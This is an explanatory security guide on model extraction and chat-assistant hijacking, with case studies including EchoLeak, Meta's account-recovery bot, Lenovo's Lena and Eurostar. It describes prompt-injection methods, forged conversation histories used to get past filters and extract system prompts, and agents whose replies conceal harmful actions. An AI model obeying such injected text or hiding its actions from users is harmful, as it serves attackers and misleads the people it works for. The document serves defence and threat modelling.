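Copying the tuned assistant at 670 queries per account would take about 75 accounts, which one determined person could open. If the assistant is free to use, that person wouldn't have to pay the $500.

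A model is worth copying when it depends on data that a competitor can't get, such as twenty years of loan defaults or corrections from expensive specialists. Otherwise, it may not be worth copying even at a low cost. For example, a competitor that likes a shop's support assistant can usually tune a model on its own support tickets and get one better suited to its products.

A fraudster would copy the fraud filter to evade it, not to compete with it. With even a rough copy, the fraudster can try thousands of variations of an order in private and submit only the one that the copy accepts. The copy only has to be accurate near the boundary between accepted and declined orders. Extraction is therefore a threat even to a company with no commercial rivals.

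A model that only employees can query is less exposed, though a departing employee could still collect answers. A company that rents an untuned model can leave this defence to the provider, but can ask how the provider detects account abuse and data extraction. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) suggests that water utilities ask this when choosing an AI vendor.

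### Defences and what they cost honest customers

**Limits on output detail.** A company can round its scores, show a band such as "medium risk", or give only the decision. Rounding alone is a weak defence. If the courier rounds its quotes to the nearest ten cents, a query for one kilometre no longer reveals the two-cent rate, but a query for 1,000 kilometres returns $24.00 and reveals it almost exactly. The courier would do better to refuse distances it doesn't serve. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers could still extract models when confidence scores were withheld altogether, but needed more queries.

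Each step leaves honest customers with less useful information. A loan applicant who is told only that they were refused can't tell what to change. US lenders can't hide everything anyway, because they have to give the main reasons for a refusal.

Language model providers can make theft harder by withholding the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a mix of training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to O'Shei's summary, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in the text that the model sends to tools, and discards stored reasoning if somebody edits an earlier message. The extraction benchmark doesn't measure distillation from ordinary answers, which no provider can withhold. O'Shei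 also objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

**Detection across accounts** is the defence that the 2026 disclosures best support, because the coordinated pattern exposed the copiers when no single account did. An ordinary company can do a modest version of this by grouping accounts by payment card, address and registration date, counting each group's queries, and flagging groups that cover the range of inputs more evenly than real customers would. The courier's real customers, for example, send parcels to particular towns and have no reason to try every weight in turn.

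The main drawback of detection is false alarms. A large client whose staff share one office connection can look like a ring of fake accounts, and so can a researcher running a benchmark. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploited most, and genuine students and small firms face those checks too. An alert should therefore lead first to human review or a phone call.

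Secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers is harder to defend. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want providers to reduce the depth of reasoning without telling the account holder, because a copier who knew would switch accounts. The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and cannot find out. A bank or an insurer should rule this out, since it would mean deliberately giving some real applicants the wrong score.

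A provider can watermark a model's text by nudging its word choices into a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Another model trained on enough of that text may pick up traces of the pattern, which would help prove where its training data came from. The owner of a scoring model can instead plant wrong answers for a few rare inputs and check whether a suspect model repeats them, but these must be inputs that no genuine customer will send. Neither method prevents copying, and a copier can weaken a text watermark by having another model rewrite the answers.

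**Contract terms.** A clause against training competing models on the outputs takes little effort to write and gives the company grounds to close an account. It works on business partners who sign under their own names and have something to lose, but it did not stop the owners of 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security, which argues for sanctions and export restrictions, also calls the industry's technical defences insufficient. A clause that is too broad also restricts honest customers, such as a client training a small program on the answers to sort its own email. The company can avoid this by banning training only for competing products.

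## Hijacking a chat interface through what it reads

A chat interface hijack makes a deployed chat system serve someone other than its deployer and its legitimate user. Someone who copies a model wants its answers, while a hijacker wants to use the deployed system itself, along with the data and tools its deployer has connected to it. In the web shop, a customer might steer the support assistant into paying a refund the shop doesn't owe, or a stranger might post a product review that changes what the assistant tells everyone else.

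### Injection, jailbreaking and plain persuasion

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions against its deployer's intent. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or leave it where the model will read it later, such as in a review, an email or a web page (indirect injection). An indirect attacker may have no account with the company, and the person using the assistant becomes a victim without doing anything unusual.

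In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to produce content that its provider has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) explains that jailbreaking involves two parties, the model's provider and a user who wants to get round the provider's safeguards. Prompt injection also involves the developer of an application built on the model, whose purposes the attacker subverts. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, makes nearly the same distinction. In definitions quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he reserves the term "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt.

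An attacker doesn't always need to override the assistant's instructions. If the shop lets its assistant grant refunds at its own discretion, a customer with a convincing false story gets the money, even if the model resists every injection. The model has done what the shop told it to do, and the shop's mistake was to give it that much authority.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

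Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem for nearly 30 years. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a shop's code pastes a customer's search text into a command, the customer can write text that the database runs as part of that command. Developers solve this with parameterised queries, in which the code sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately. The database then never treats that text as a command.

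In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. This resembles SQL injection because something supplied as data has acted as an instruction. But a database processes data and instructions differently, so a developer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, or word fragment, from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands that a developer could close to outsiders.

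Providers try to create the distinction through training. Chat systems label each passage with a role, such as "system" for the deployer's instructions, "user" for the customer's words and "tool" for fetched material. Providers then train the model to give system text the most authority. This helps, but the model can still disregard the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style affected this representation more than the label did. Models represented text that sounded like a trusted role much as they represented text from that role. When the researchers inserted forged reasoning that imitated the model's own, attacks that had almost never worked succeeded 60% of the time. They could also predict success from the degree of confusion before the model produced its first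 token.

David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have picked a poor use for a language model. He recommends distrusting any product that claims to stop injection altogether. His argument is about how models work, not how often attacks succeed, so it is compatible with the large improvements that developers measured in 2026. Those improvements make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

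### What happened to Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta extended an AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and let it reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. People locked out of their accounts had long complained that they couldn't reach a human. Within weeks, attackers were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts.

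Krebs on Security (2026) describes the sequence from a video the hackers released. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a connection's origin, to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker then started a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which let the attacker set a new password. The code proved only that the attacker could open their own mailbox. According to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026), TechCrunch verified that such a mailbox did receive a code.

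The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Someone also took over the dormant Obama White House account, but Meta disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Other attackers advertised short, collectible usernames for sale.

According to Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. Hackers may have known of the method earlier, since 404 Media found them discussing it in March (MacRumors, 2026). The end date is also uncertain, because Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, but The Next Web relays reports of further takeovers on 2 June.

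this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports the total as "at least" 20,225. This is probably the wrong way round. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted people who met three conditions: someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent by text message), and an intruder had probably entered the account. Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of those logins may have been by the real owners. SecurityWeek reads the national total in the same way.

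Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication protected an account. MacRumors wrote at first that the attack appeared to bypass it in some cases, but Meta says attackers could log in only where the owner hadn't enabled it. The total of 20,225 can't settle this, because Meta left protected accounts out of the count. But the hackers said their method failed against protected accounts, according to Krebs on Security, and they had no reason to play it down. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) on 10 June to say that attackers could trigger reset requests on protected accounts but couldn't take them over, which probably explains the conflicting reports.

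### Was it prompt injection?

Experts who spoke to Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought it hardly qualified. He advised against connecting a support bot to anything that allows a one-step account takeover.

Meta's explanation supports him. The company told Nebraska that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code, which should have checked whether the email address already belonged to the account. A model immune to injection therefore wouldn't have prevented the takeovers. With the same check missing, a web form that asked for a username and an email address would also have sent the reset link to the attacker.

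The incident could also count as direct injection, because the attacker's text caused the assistant to do something that Meta plainly didn't want, and some definitions require no more than that. Meta also has a commercial reason to blame ordinary code for the failure of an AI product, and it declined to give Reuters more details. If Meta had instructed the assistant to confirm ownership and attackers talked it out of doing so, that part of the attack would count as injection. But Meta promises to check the address before any reset begins, which is consistent with its claim that ordinary code failed, so the attackers clearly hijacked the assistant but it is doubtful that they did so by injection.

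The fault is better described as a confused deputy attack, a term security engineers used long before chatbots. In such an attack, a program with more rights than its caller acts for that caller. Meta's recovery system could change the login details of any account, and it used that access on behalf of whoever was chatting, including an attacker who had no right to change any of them. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

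Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the caller's rights before every action. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they cannot reliably identify whose wishes a text represents. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model has direct access to its tools, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. For Meta, the worst outcome would have been a stranger resetting any account without a second login step. A team could have identified this risk without knowing anything about language models, and a STRIDE review could have listed it under spoofing or elevation of privilege. Meta also seems to have treated a familiar location as evidence of ownership, although anyone can fake one with a VPN.

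### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak is much harder to explain as an ordinary bug. It was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs its stages. The attacker had no access to Copilot and only needed to send an employee an email.

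The email carried no malicious attachment, so an ordinary mail filter had little to catch. Microsoft also used a classifier, a program trained to spot injected instructions, but the email got past it because it was worded as a business request to the human recipient. The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieved it along with internal material, which put an outsider's text and the company's confidential information into the same input.

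Copilot followed the instructions in the stranger's text, and its answer included a reference to a web image whose address contained confidential details. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. When the answer appeared on screen, the employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which would send the address to the attacker. Microsoft also allowed the page to load images only from a list of approved domains, but the researchers got round this by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the list. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

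Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link, although they do have to ask Copilot a question. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and both published details in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak shows that such an attack can work against a major commercial product with several defences, but not how often criminals attempt one.

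Copilot was a confused deputy too, but a simple check on the user's rights would not have helped, because the employee was entitled to see every document that Copilot opened. The email's sender had no such right, but by the time Copilot wrote its answer, nothing in the system tracked which words had come from the sender. Network-level threat modelling would also have revealed little wrong, because the email arrived by a permitted route, the employee had logged in properly, and the outgoing request went to Microsoft. EchoLeak is therefore better evidence than the Meta case, and far better evidence than weight theft, that network-level threat models can miss AI threats. However, Reddy and Gujral match the stages of the attack to existing controls in a general NIST catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on information flow. Security teams already had suitable controls but needed to apply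 them between an assistant and its user's own mailbox.

### How often the attacks work

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve their goal. The largest tests have been public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate set policies. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. Indirect injection succeeded more often than direct injection.

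Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested indirect injection alone, with 464 participants and 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an innocent task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and let the participant write one passage of the material the agent would read. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened, because many users read nothing else. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But they had only one turn,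 whereas a real attacker might build up an attack over several messages.

An average over all attempts includes many clumsy ones. In late 2025, a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition, tested the same Claude Opus 4.5 against strong attacks only. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Resistance also depends on the setting: VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a graphical interface.

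| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
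| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Only the last three rows come from the same test. Anthropic published them in its safety report on Opus 5. The company was comparing its own product with a rival's, but it used an external benchmark. Anthropic has since described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on that benchmark.

Anthropic's browser tests are more useful to a company deciding how to protect an assistant. They used 129 environments containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Anthropic then switched on "auto mode", which inspects what the model reads for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions before they run. The rate fell to 0.08% for Opus 4.8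 and to zero for the other two, so the choice of model hardly mattered with the safeguards on. But auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out, so a company that builds an assistant on the same model shouldn't expect the same result.

Attackers who adapt to a published defence can often defeat it, even when its designers had recorded no successful attacks against it.

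### Chatbots on ordinary websites

Small companies often install a chatbot as a plugin, a ready-made add-on for their website. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 such plugins and found them on more than 10,000 sites. Fifteen could collect text from the company's pages for the chatbot to use, and none of these separated the company's product descriptions from customer reviews. Seven inserted this material under the "system" label, which gave a stranger's review the same standing as the company's instructions.

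To find out whether real shops were exposed, the researchers picked 100 with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Where a shop displayed reviews, they asked its chatbot about a particular customer's complaint, without planting anything themselves. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the review, and an attacker's review could have reached the model in the same way. The 13% figure covers only shops using this plugin, and it may be too low even for them, because some chatbots refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each at most five questions.

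Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, also trusted the visitor's browser to supply the conversation history. An attacker could therefore forge earlier messages, in most cases including system messages, which made direct injection three to eight times as effective. Only 125 of the 200 sites that the researchers spot-checked had a working chatbot, so not all of the 8,000 were at risk. The maker of the most popular plugin has fixed this flaw. The other sites are examples of how an application can undo protection that the provider trained into the model.

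People have also started to plant instructions for AI systems on the open web. Google searched for them in a web crawl that covers two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One invisible passage told visiting AI agents to change their tone, and others tried to improve a site's search ranking. Many of the examples Google describes are mild like these, but the same technique could deliver more harmful instructions.

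### Which defences hold when the model is fooled

Some defences make it less likely that a model will follow an attacker's text. Others limit what happens if it does.

| Defence | What it does | Effect once the model follows an attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks text that resembles an attack | None |
| Model training | Teaches the model to give outside text less authority | None |
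| Separating untrusted content | Marks outside text, or keeps it out of the input | None if the text is only marked |
| Least privilege | Removes data and tools that the task doesn't need | The attacker gets only what is left |
| Authorisation check in code | Refuses actions to which the user has no right | The action fails |
| Human approval | Makes an action wait for a person | The person can stop it |

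**Input filters** are an easy way to catch careless attacks. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers do better. In Anthropic's coding tests, attackers beat Opus 5 at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios without a check on incoming text, and in 4 of 40 with one. But a classifier was the first barrier to fail in EchoLeak.

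Model training produced most of the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and a company that rents its model gets such gains by upgrading. The company can add a little through its own system prompt. Kaya and colleagues found that strict instructions could stop a shop's chatbot from doing unrelated work, such as writing code for strangers, but did little to stop attackers from misusing its tools.

**Separating untrusted content** can mean putting tags around a review or an email to distinguish it from the deployer's text. This makes injection harder, but the model may still ignore the tags. Leaving the content out is more reliable. A shop whose assistant only answers questions about refunds loses little by excluding customer reviews from the retrieval store. Excluding email from Copilot would make it much less useful, because people use it to find things in their email.

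**Least privilege** means giving a program only the rights its task requires. David C passes on a simple version for language models, from an exchange between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Copilot could have summarised the stranger's email but couldn't have opened internal files while the email was in its input. The drawback is that Copilot also couldn't compare a supplier's genuine offer with last year's contract.

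**Authorisation checks in ordinary code** give the strongest protection for actions. Suppose the shop's assistant calls the refund tool for a $40 kettle. The tool takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the conversation. It checks that the order belongs to that customer and hasn't already been refunded, limits the refund to the price paid, and sends the money only to the original card. Even an attacker who completely controls the model can't refund somebody else's order or redirect the money. At worst, a customer can get $40 back for a kettle that works, which is also possible with human staff.

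These checks protect information less well, because EchoLeak used documents that the employee was allowed to read. To prevent such leaks, the company has to control where an answer can send data, for example by never loading images from outside addresses. The refund tool's checks also can't stop a hijacked assistant from telling a customer something false.

**Human approval** works only if the person sees what the assistant is actually about to do. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successful attacks usually left a reassuring final reply, so an employee who approves a refund based on the assistant's summary may be approving a different action. The approval screen should take the amount, recipient and order number directly from the tool request. It should also appear rarely, perhaps only for refunds above $100, because people who approve fifty routine requests a day stop reading them.

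The account's owner is the best person for an account recovery tool to ask for confirmation. Meta could have sent a confirmation to the email address already on file before attaching a new one, which would have stopped a stranger who didn't control the old mailbox. But customers who had lost access to that mailbox couldn't have confirmed the change. They would have needed a slower proof of identity, and Meta had built the assistant to avoid that delay.

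## Hijacking a chat interface through the software, accounts and settings around it

An attacker can also take over a chat system whose model works as intended. The model depends on a web page that displays its answers, a platform that runs it, keys that connect it to other systems, and a system prompt. An attacker who controls any of these may be able to read customers' conversations, show customers false answers, or reach the company's other data.

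A security team can distinguish this kind of hijack from prompt injection by imagining the model replaced with a human clerk or a fixed script. If the flaw would remain, it is in the surrounding software, accounts or settings, and a better model won't fix it. The flaw in Meta's support assistant was of this kind, since a fixed script connected to the same faulty recovery code would also have sent reset codes to strangers.

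### Lenovo: an answer that ran as code

In July 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found that they could use Lena, the customer service assistant on Lenovo's website, to steal login sessions. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a single 400-character message that opened with an ordinary question about a laptop. The message then asked for the answer in HTML, the language of web pages, with an image that didn't exist and code that would send the browser's cookies to the researchers' server when the image failed to load. Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote the answer as requested.

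A session cookie is a small piece of data that shows a website that a browser has already logged in. Anyone who copies one can usually act as that user without a password. Lenovo's server stored the conversation with the code still in it, so an attacker could steal a support agent's cookie by asking for a human. When the agent opened the conversation, the code would run again, this time in the agent's browser. With the agent's cookie, the attacker could enter the support platform and read other customers' live chats, and possibly old ones.

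Any visitor to the site could have tried this. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether criminals did so before Lenovo fixed the flaw. Cybernews adds that an attacker might have been able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but its researchers did not test this.

Web developers call this flaw cross-site scripting. The routine defence is to convert the characters that mark code into harmless symbols before the page displays text from outside, so that the browser shows the text instead of running it. Lenovo could also have used a standard setting that stops scripts on the page from reading the login cookie. That would have prevented the cookie theft, but not other uses of the code, such as showing the agent a fake login form.

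Lena's case combines both kinds of hijack, because the researchers also had to use prompt injection to get the model to write the code. Lenovo mentioned only cross-site scripting in its statement. That description is incomplete, but cross-site scripting is the right flaw to fix, because a page that never runs the model's answers as code is safe from this attack even if the prompt injection succeeds.

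### Eurostar: trusting the visitor's browser

Pen Test Partners, a security testing company, examined Eurostar's public chatbot in 2025 under the train operator's policy for reporting flaws. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the four weaknesses it found. In the most interesting one, the visitor's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server on every turn, but the server checked only that the newest message had passed the content filter. A visitor could therefore rewrite earlier messages, and the model would treat them as genuine. The tester, Ross Donald, used this to get round the filter and extract the system prompt and the model's name.

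The page also displayed the chatbot's HTML without sanitizing it, as Lenovo's did, and the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. Donald suspected that an attacker could combine these flaws to plant code in another customer's chat, but did not try it.

Altering the conversation history is like altering the price in a web shop's order form. The server can prevent it by keeping its own copy or by checking a signature on every message. Kaya and colleagues found eight chatbot plugins that allowed this tampering. A survey of 20 plugins by the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation also found three, used by more than 500 websites, that included the system prompt in requests from the visitor's browser. Anyone could read the prompt there without querying the model.

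The blogger mldangelo, who works on the testing tool Promptfoo, argues that the findings in Eurostar's case amount to one low-severity web bug plus some sensible advice. Donald had only run code in his own browser and reached nobody else's data. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot "did not have access to other systems". The criticism fairly describes what Donald demonstrated. But mldangelo also lists conditions that would have made the bug serious, including a support agent opening the stored conversation, which is how the attack on Lenovo would have worked. The danger of the display flaw therefore depended on who else would open the transcript, and a company can change that without touching the chatbot, for example by giving support staff a new screen that shows transcripts.

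### What happened to Eurostar's report

According to City AM, Pen Test Partners emailed its findings on 11 June 2025, followed up on 18 June, and received no reply. After nearly a month, it used LinkedIn to reach Eurostar's head of security, who told it to use the reporting programme it had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and no longer had a record of the report. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Donald replies that blackmail requires a threat and that they had made none.

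Eurostar says it addressed the issues promptly. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. Lenovo handled a more dangerous flaw better. According to the dates in ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious code*, it acknowledged the report after 15 days and had mitigated the problem within 27.

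A company can avoid most of Eurostar's trouble with little effort. When it changes the supplier or the form for reports, it should keep checking the old address and move open reports to the new system. Each report needs a number, a named owner and an acknowledgement within a few days. The acknowledgement can say that the company considers the flaw minor, as Eurostar might reasonably have done. The company should not suggest blackmail unless somebody has made a demand backed by a threat, because an unfounded suggestion may lead the next researcher to publish without warning the company.

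### Dialogflow CX: an editor of one bot could control the others

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots and voice assistants. Developers can add their own small programs, called Code Blocks, to a bot. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all bots in the same Google Cloud project, the container in which a customer groups its cloud resources, ran their Code Blocks in one shared environment. One file in that environment executed all the Code Blocks, and any Code Block could overwrite that file.

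Working only in their own project, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, replaced the file with their own version. The new file could copy each conversation to an outside server and make any of the bots display whatever text the researchers chose, such as a request to log in again. They could then restore the original Code Block so that the bot's settings looked normal while their file kept running. The environment also had open access to the internet, so data could leave even if a customer had set up Google's controls to prevent it.

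An attacker needed permission to edit at least one such bot, which limits the realistic attackers to malicious insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Varonis knows of no real attack, and Google told Axios that it had no indication that customers were compromised (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). The lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring, because Google's logs did not record the file being overwritten.

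Giving each bot a separate environment would have stopped one bot's editor from reaching the rest, but only Google could do that. Customers could restrict who edited their bots and put sensitive bots in their own projects. Two other Dialogflow CX flaws support this separation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one, fixed in February 2025, that let some people with rights over a single bot gain rights across the project. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes the other, which Google patched in March 2026 and which could have let certain users take over a whole project by importing a malicious file. A security team should therefore assume that anyone who can edit one bot may be able to control every bot in the same project, regardless of the permission settings.

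### Drift: the keys behind the chat window

Nobody has reported criminals exploiting the Lenovo, Eurostar or Dialogflow flaws. The Drift breach, by contrast, was an attack on hundreds of companies. Drift is a chat assistant that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to their other systems, notably Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Each connection uses an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password.

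The attackers had access to the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, as early as March 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Salesloft had not explained how they did either. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but Google then found that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

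The attackers did not need the chat window to get into the Salesforce system of Cloudflare, a network company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they first logged in on 12 August and spent several days studying how the system was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted keys and passwords into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, saw no sign that they had been misused, and replaced them all. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted such credentials, which could give access to other systems.

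Okta, which sells login software, was also a Drift customer, and the attackers tried to use one of its tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The article also promotes Okta's own products, but this restriction is a Salesforce feature. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't use it because someone has to set it up by hand with information from every supplier.

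### Grok: somebody changed the instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The Star (2025) identifies the person only as an employee.

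No customer data leaked, but for several hours one person controlled what a widely used chatbot told the public. The change required only the ability to deploy a new prompt, not skill at attacking AI systems. It counts as a hijack only if nobody in charge had approved it, and the only evidence for that is xAI's word. Newsday reported that the company had already blamed an employee in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

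xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and admitted that someone had "circumvented" it. To stop a determined employee, the software that puts prompts into use has to refuse any version that a second person hasn't approved. xAI promised extra checks of this sort and began to publish Grok's prompts.

### How much of this is new?

The table applies the test of the clerk or fixed script to all five cases.

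| Case | With a clerk or fixed script in place of the model | Older name for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | The page would still run code, but the attacker would need another way to get the code into the chat | Cross-site scripting |
| Eurostar | The display and identifier flaws would remain, but a forged history would matter much less | Trusting data from the browser |
| Dialogflow CX | The flaw would remain | Poor isolation between programs |
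| Drift | The flaw would remain | Stolen access tokens |
| Grok | The flaw would remain, since a clerk might also follow a forged memo | Unauthorised change |

In the last three cases, the attackers did not have to fool a model. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent* presented the Drift breach as an AI story, but two months later attackers did much the same thing with tokens from Gainsight, whose software manages customer relationships. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the same restrictions protected Okta again. A network-level threat model that included suppliers' tokens would have covered both breaches.

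These cases therefore suggest that companies install chatbots without the checks they apply to other software. They are poor evidence that AI systems need an entirely new kind of security. A team may treat the chat window as part of the marketing site and the system prompt as copywriting, in which case neither gets a security review. The model also adds a difficulty because visitors partly control a chatbot's answers, whereas a help page displayed only text the company had written.

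### Controls for the page, the platform, the tokens and the prompt

The web shop should treat its assistant's answers like a stranger's product review and display them as plain text. If the answers need links, the model can return the number of a help article, and the page can build the link from the shop's own list. These measures have to apply on every screen that shows the conversation, including the one support staff use. Cybernews also recommends limiting the characters that customers may type, but this is weaker protection because a customer can describe the desired code in ordinary words and let the model write it. As a second barrier, the shop can give browsers a list of the addresses from which its pages may load material. The list should be short, because EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list through a service that was on it.

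To keep customers' sessions apart, the server should create a long random identifier for each conversation, tie it to the customer's login or browser session, and refuse requests that don't match. It should also store the conversation history itself. Bots that handle payments or medical details should run in a different cloud project from the bot that answers questions about opening hours. This means more projects to administer, so a small company might separate only the one or two bots that could do serious damage.

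The most useful way to limit a token is to restrict what it can open. A website chat tool may need to add a new contact to the customer database, but it rarely needs to read years of support cases. The next most useful limit is on the addresses from which the token works. Where a supplier supports it, the company can also bind the token to one program, which must prove that it holds a matching secret key. A copied token is then useless without the key.

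Short token lifetimes mainly protect against the misuse of old, forgotten tokens. Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its connected services every week, but the attackers took less than five days to get from their first login to the theft. If they still had access to the supplier's store, they could also have collected the new tokens. A company should also keep a list of its tokens and practise revoking them, since Cloudflare did not hear of the breach until three days after Salesloft had cut the Salesforce connections.

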